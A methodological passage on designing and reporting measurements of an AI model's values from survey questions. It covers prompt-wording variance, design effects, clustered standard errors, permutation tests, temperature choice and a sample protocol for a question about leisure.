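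A more decisive experiment would find the direction with the options in both orders, then apply it while the model plans someone's week or writes an article. If one direction changed how much weight the model gave to leisure in all these tasks without affecting unrelated choices, that would support a general disposition. If each task needed its own direction, the view of Trhlik and colleagues would be more plausible. If a direction worked only on survey questions, the survey would have measured little more than how the model answers surveys.

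## How should such a measurement be designed and reported?

Even a claim limited to neutral survey prompts covers far more prompts than anyone can test. A researcher tries a few of the possible wordings and samples a few of the possible replies to each, and a different selection would have produced a somewhat different score. The researcher should design the measurement to keep the error from this selection small, and report how large it is.

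### Why more replies to one prompt don't remove its error

A score can vary with the items, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the random draw of each reply. Suppose a researcher can afford 100 calls to a model (one prompt and one reply each) for the leisure item, which has a four-point scale. The model's average score varies between wordings with a variance of 0.04, and its replies to any one wording vary with a variance of 0.16. With P randomly chosen wordings and R replies to each, the standard error of the overall average is:

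SE = √(0.04 / P + 0.16 / (P × R))

| Design | Variance from wording | Variance from sampling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 replies | 0.0400 | 0.0016 | 0.20 |
| 10 wordings, 10 replies each | 0.0040 | 0.0016 | 0.075 |
| 100 wordings, 1 reply each | 0.0004 | 0.0016 | 0.045 |
| 1 wording, 10,000 replies | 0.0400 | 0.00002 | 0.20 |

The first three designs have the same sampling variance because they all use 100 calls. Only new wordings reduce the first part of the error, so even 10,000 replies to one prompt leave the standard error at 0.20.

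A researcher who uses only one prompt can't see this problem in the data. The standard error calculated from the spread of the 100 replies is 0.04, which gives a margin of about ±0.08 points, but the real margin is about ±0.40.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula for studies with many items. A simplified version, for I items, is:

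Var(average) = V(items) / I + V(wordings) / P + V(items × wordings) / (I × P) + V(replies) / (I × P × R)

The third term covers wordings that shift the answers to some items more than others. The first term matters only if the claim extends beyond the items in the test. A researcher who asks a single question about leisure, however carefully, learns little about how the model would answer other questions about leisure.

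Adding items doesn't reduce the second term, because every item shares the same carrier prompts. The error estimate can therefore get worse as a study grows. Messing showed this with votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two AI replies. When a single model with a single prompt judged the replies, the usual 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained the target value only 78% of the time, because they were narrower but centered on an average that was slightly wrong.

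Option order often pushes answers in a consistent direction, so counterbalancing is better than choosing an order at random.

### Why repeated replies don't count as new items

Thirty replies to one question are not 30 independent pieces of evidence. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, using a formula from Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of replies per item and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same item. The effective sample size is the total number of replies divided by the design effect. If a model always repeats its answer to an item, ρ is 1 and 30 replies to that item count as one.

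The GYROval benchmark comes close to this extreme. Didenko and colleagues drew 30 replies to each of 225 scenarios at T = 0 from most of their models, or 6,750 per model. The median ρ was 0.985, which gives a design effect of about 29.6 and an effective sample size of about 228. If a model chose the secular or emancipative option 60% of the time, treating all the replies as independent would give a margin of error of ±1.2 percentage points instead of ±6.4. The researchers avoided this mistake by averaging the replies to each scenario and using the repeats only to check consistency.

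In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller recommends the same procedure and gives a formula for items that come in related groups, or clusters:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of scores, s̄ is their average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scores in the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the clustered standard error is larger than SE. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Value questionnaires can have clusters too, such as several questions about family. But clustering by item doesn't account for the effect of the carrier prompt, which a study with only one instruction can't measure, even if it has 225 items.

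### How to spend a fixed number of calls

Some experiments also support varying the prompt instead of repeating it, though most of them tested ability. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Peiyi Wang and colleagues in which models judged pairs of answers. Six GPT-4 judgements matched human judgements 60.9% of the time when the answers were always in the same order, and 62.5% of the time when the six were divided between both orders. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. Dividing the judgements gave small gains at no extra cost.

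Wording can also change which model ranks higher. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), as reported by Didenko and colleagues, compared model rankings across prompt templates on 25 tasks. On 10 of them, agreement between the rankings was below 0.55 on a scale where 1 means identical. On 15 of the 25, at least one pair of paraphrases produced negatively correlated rankings.

PromptEval reduces the computation needed to test many wordings by trying each template on only some of the questions and estimating the missing results with a statistical model. Didenko and colleagues report that it recovered the spread of scores over 100 templates with the computation of two ordinary evaluations. The best and worst templates differed by about 10% within a subject, but the ranking of models averaged over subjects hardly changed. The method could suit a long value questionnaire, but it can't help much with a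 single leisure item, because there are no results from other questions to use.

Wording isn't always the main problem. In Messing's data on the exam benchmark MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four instructions, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth instruction didn't ask for a letter as the answer, so many replies ran too long and were cut off. Messing excluded it, but including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. How much wording seems to matter therefore depends heavily on which prompts a researcher accepts as equivalent.

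In ratings of whether AI replies were safe, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Researchers who use a model to label free-form answers in a value study should therefore probably try several judge models before adding more wordings.

There is no number of replies that suits every study, as the history of one proposed standard shows. Žatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied how often to repeat questions about which brands a model recommends. The first version of the paper recommended 5, 10 or 15 replies, depending on the purpose. Žatuchin later withdrew these numbers because they came from the analysis code's synthetic data generator and not from real answers. (Žatuchin is also affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.)

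The corrected paper uses a reliability coefficient, G, which is the share of the variation in average scores that comes from real differences between questions:

G = V(questions) / (V(questions) + V(replies) / n)

Setting G to 0.8 and solving for n gives the paper's new rule, n = 4 × V(replies) / V(questions), with both variances estimated from a pilot study. With five replies each, G was 0.96 for 250 different questions, where one or two replies would have been enough to reach 0.8. It was only 0.27 for five versions of one question about gifts, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. Under the rule, those versions would need 54 replies each if G was 0.27 and 19 if it was 0.52, but no number would be enough if it was 0.00.

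In a study of default values, a low G between wordings would be a good result, because it would mean the wordings differ little compared with the random draws. A researcher can use the rule to work out how many replies are needed to distinguish between questions, which is a different aim from estimating one average over many wordings.

Žatuchin's *Where Does the Noise Come From?* (2026) calculates how to divide a budget between languages, models, wordings and repeats. Based on 12,933 answers about 20 brands, it estimates that a sixth reply to the same prompt would barely reduce the error in ranking the brands, while adding languages or models would help far more. These estimates come from one dataset and have no confidence intervals. The outcome was also weak for this purpose, because software scored 91.9% of the answers as exactly neutral.

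If wordings were free, the best design would use a new one for every call. But people have to write and check them, and without repeats a researcher can't separate the effect of wording from chance. A standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of replies per wording:

R = √((cost of a wording / cost of a call) × V(replies) / V(wordings))

With the variances from the first example, R is √(25 × 4) = 10 if a wording costs as much as 25 calls, and √(4 × 4) = 4 if it costs as much as four calls.

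### Testing a difference when the wording varies

Comparing two models or conditions creates a further problem, because one wording can shift many answers at once. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, demonstrated this with simulated shoppers, giving ten models personas and asking each persona whether it would be interested in a product that a customer had mentioned. They divided 50 paraphrases of one message about sneakers into two groups and compared the groups to see how often standard tests find a difference that isn't there.

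A valid test at the 5% level should report a difference about 5% of the time when there is none. With 50 personas, the sign test, which counts how many personas lean each way, reported one 31% to 72% of the time for the nine models that didn't answer "yes" to everything. The test treats the personas as independent, but a paraphrase that makes one persona more interested tends to affect the others too. The same could happen with the items of a value questionnaire. If an instruction makes a model more positive about everything, a test that treats 50 items as independent counts that shift 50 times.

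Helm and Priebe's alternative is a permutation test that uses the wording as the unit of analysis. Suppose two models answer the leisure question in six wordings, and the first model's average is higher in all six. If the models did not really differ, each of the six differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Only the all-positive and all-negative patterns give an average difference as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/64, or 3.1%. In the sneaker comparison with 50 personas, this test produced false positives 2% to 8% of the time.

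The researchers then compared sneakers with boots to see how often the test detected a real difference. With 50 personas and the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, it did so 49% of the time with 5 wordings and 20 replies to each, and every time with 20 wordings and 5 replies to each. Part of this gain arises because five wordings allow only 32 patterns, so the smallest possible exact p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% threshold. The test therefore needs at least six wordings, and preferably many more.

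When two models are compared, both should receive exactly the same prompts. By Miller's formula, if their scores on the same questions vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, analysing the difference on each question halves the variance of the comparison without adding any questions. Detecting small differences still requires many questions. Didenko and colleagues, citing Miller's calculations, put the number at about 1,000 for a good chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points.

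### Temperature 0 or sampling?

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, but Didenko and colleagues used T = 0 for their main test. Testing at a second temperature barely changed the models' ranking, though they acknowledge that their main scores still include any distortion introduced by T = 0.

At T = 0, a researcher can use nearly every call to test a new wording or item, but a narrow preference looks the same as a strong one. Sampling several replies per question shows the difference but takes more calls, and the benefit of each extra reply soon shrinks. In the earlier example, where the probability of "yes" was spread evenly across questions, collecting two replies per question instead of one lowers the variance of the average by a third. Four replies lower it by half, and no number of replies lowers it by more than two-thirds. For models that answer without reasoning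 first, token probabilities, where available, show how strong a preference is without repeated sampling.

Even at T = 0, a measurement needs a few repeats. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models graded the same 15 exam answers three times at this setting. Agreement between the runs, where 1 is perfect, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) suggests reporting both the share of questions on which every run produced identical text and the share on which every run gave the same final answer, which is the figure that matters for a survey.

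Researchers should choose the temperature to fit their claim. A temperature of 0 suits a claim about a model's most likely answer, but researchers who want to report how often users would get each answer have to sample at the temperature those users have.

### Original survey questions or new ones?

If a survey question keeps its original wording, researchers can compare the model's answers directly with people's. But the model may have seen the questionnaire in its training data, perhaps along with published results. Didenko and colleagues note that other researchers have documented this for the Big Five Inventory and the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

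New items make memorised answers less likely, but they have drawbacks. Didenko and colleagues generated their scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the twenty models they tested, and had three experts screen the scenarios. No human sample has answered them, so nobody can say whether a model's score is high by human standards.

New wording can also be less stable. Didenko and colleagues cite Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), who calculated the ratio of the noise in each item to the differences between models. For their least stable item, this ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95 when they returned to the original survey wording. This favours the original, but not decisively, since a memorised answer would be stable too. Using both versions and reporting them separately takes little extra work and shows whether the choice of wording affects the results.

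### A protocol for the leisure question

The following design would suit a study of how one model rates leisure under neutral survey prompts:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Wordings | 20 prompts with different instructions; 10 use the original question and 10 use different checked paraphrases |
| Option order | Both directions of the scale for every prompt |
| Replies | 5 for each prompt and order, each in a new conversation |
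| Temperature | The provider's default |
| Total | 20 × 2 × 5 = 200 calls |

Every prompt gets a new instruction because changing the instruction has often affected answers more than faithfully rewording the question. The paraphrases should keep "in your life" because "human life" would change the question's meaning.

A pilot with five of the prompts would take 50 calls and show whether these numbers are reasonable. Suppose the five prompt averages, each based on ten replies, have a variance of 0.056, and replies to the same prompt have a variance of 0.16. Random variation among replies accounts for 0.16/10, or 0.016, of the variance in the averages, which leaves 0.04 for wording. An estimate from five prompts is rough, but it's enough to reveal a serious problem. With these variances, the full design has a standard error of about 0.05.

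The researcher should calculate that error from the 20 prompt averages, not from the 200 replies. Five replies are enough for this purpose but too few to compare two individual prompts. Žatuchin's simulations, with five replies per condition, detected even a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time.

Reporting how often the same list position wins in both orders would catch answers that don't depend on the content. So would asking separately whether leisure is unimportant, with the answers to that question left out of the average.

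The report should give the exact model version, the dates, the interface, the system message and the full text of every prompt. It should list the temperature, top-p, reasoning setting and reply limit, and explain how software or a judge turned replies into scores. It should also count refusals and unreadable replies separately for each prompt and order.

QSTN, a free tool by Kreutner and colleagues, can reverse or shuffle options, change their labels, add paraphrases and typing errors, and switch between readouts. It also has an interface for people who don't write code. These variations belong in the design because they can change a model's answers. In tests by QSTN's developers, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were fully robust for 69% of questions when the options were reversed and for 55% when the question was paraphrased.

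*R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Borin and colleagues, 2025) describes software, also called R.U.Psycho, that stores the models, prompt template, questionnaire and settings in one configuration file that others can run again. The software also flags refusals and marks ambiguous replies as inconclusive. Its developers chose a template that asks for answers in JSON, a structured data format, because it produced the fewest unusable replies. They tested the template with personas, so a study of default values would need a template without a persona and should check whether the JSON format changes the answers.

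A successful measurement might support a report like this: "In December 2026, we asked this version of the model, without a persona and at its default temperature, to rate the importance of leisure from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). Its average rating was 1.76, with a 95% interval from 1.65 to 1.87 across neutral prompts of this kind. It chose 'rather important' in 74% of valid replies and refused 2% of the time."

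To claim that the model rates leisure as more important than another model does, the researcher would have to give both models the same 20 prompts and test the wording-by-wording differences between their ratings. To make a claim about how the model writes articles or weekly plans, the researcher would also have to vary the deployment context, because adding more neutral wordings doesn't show what the model does in those tasks.
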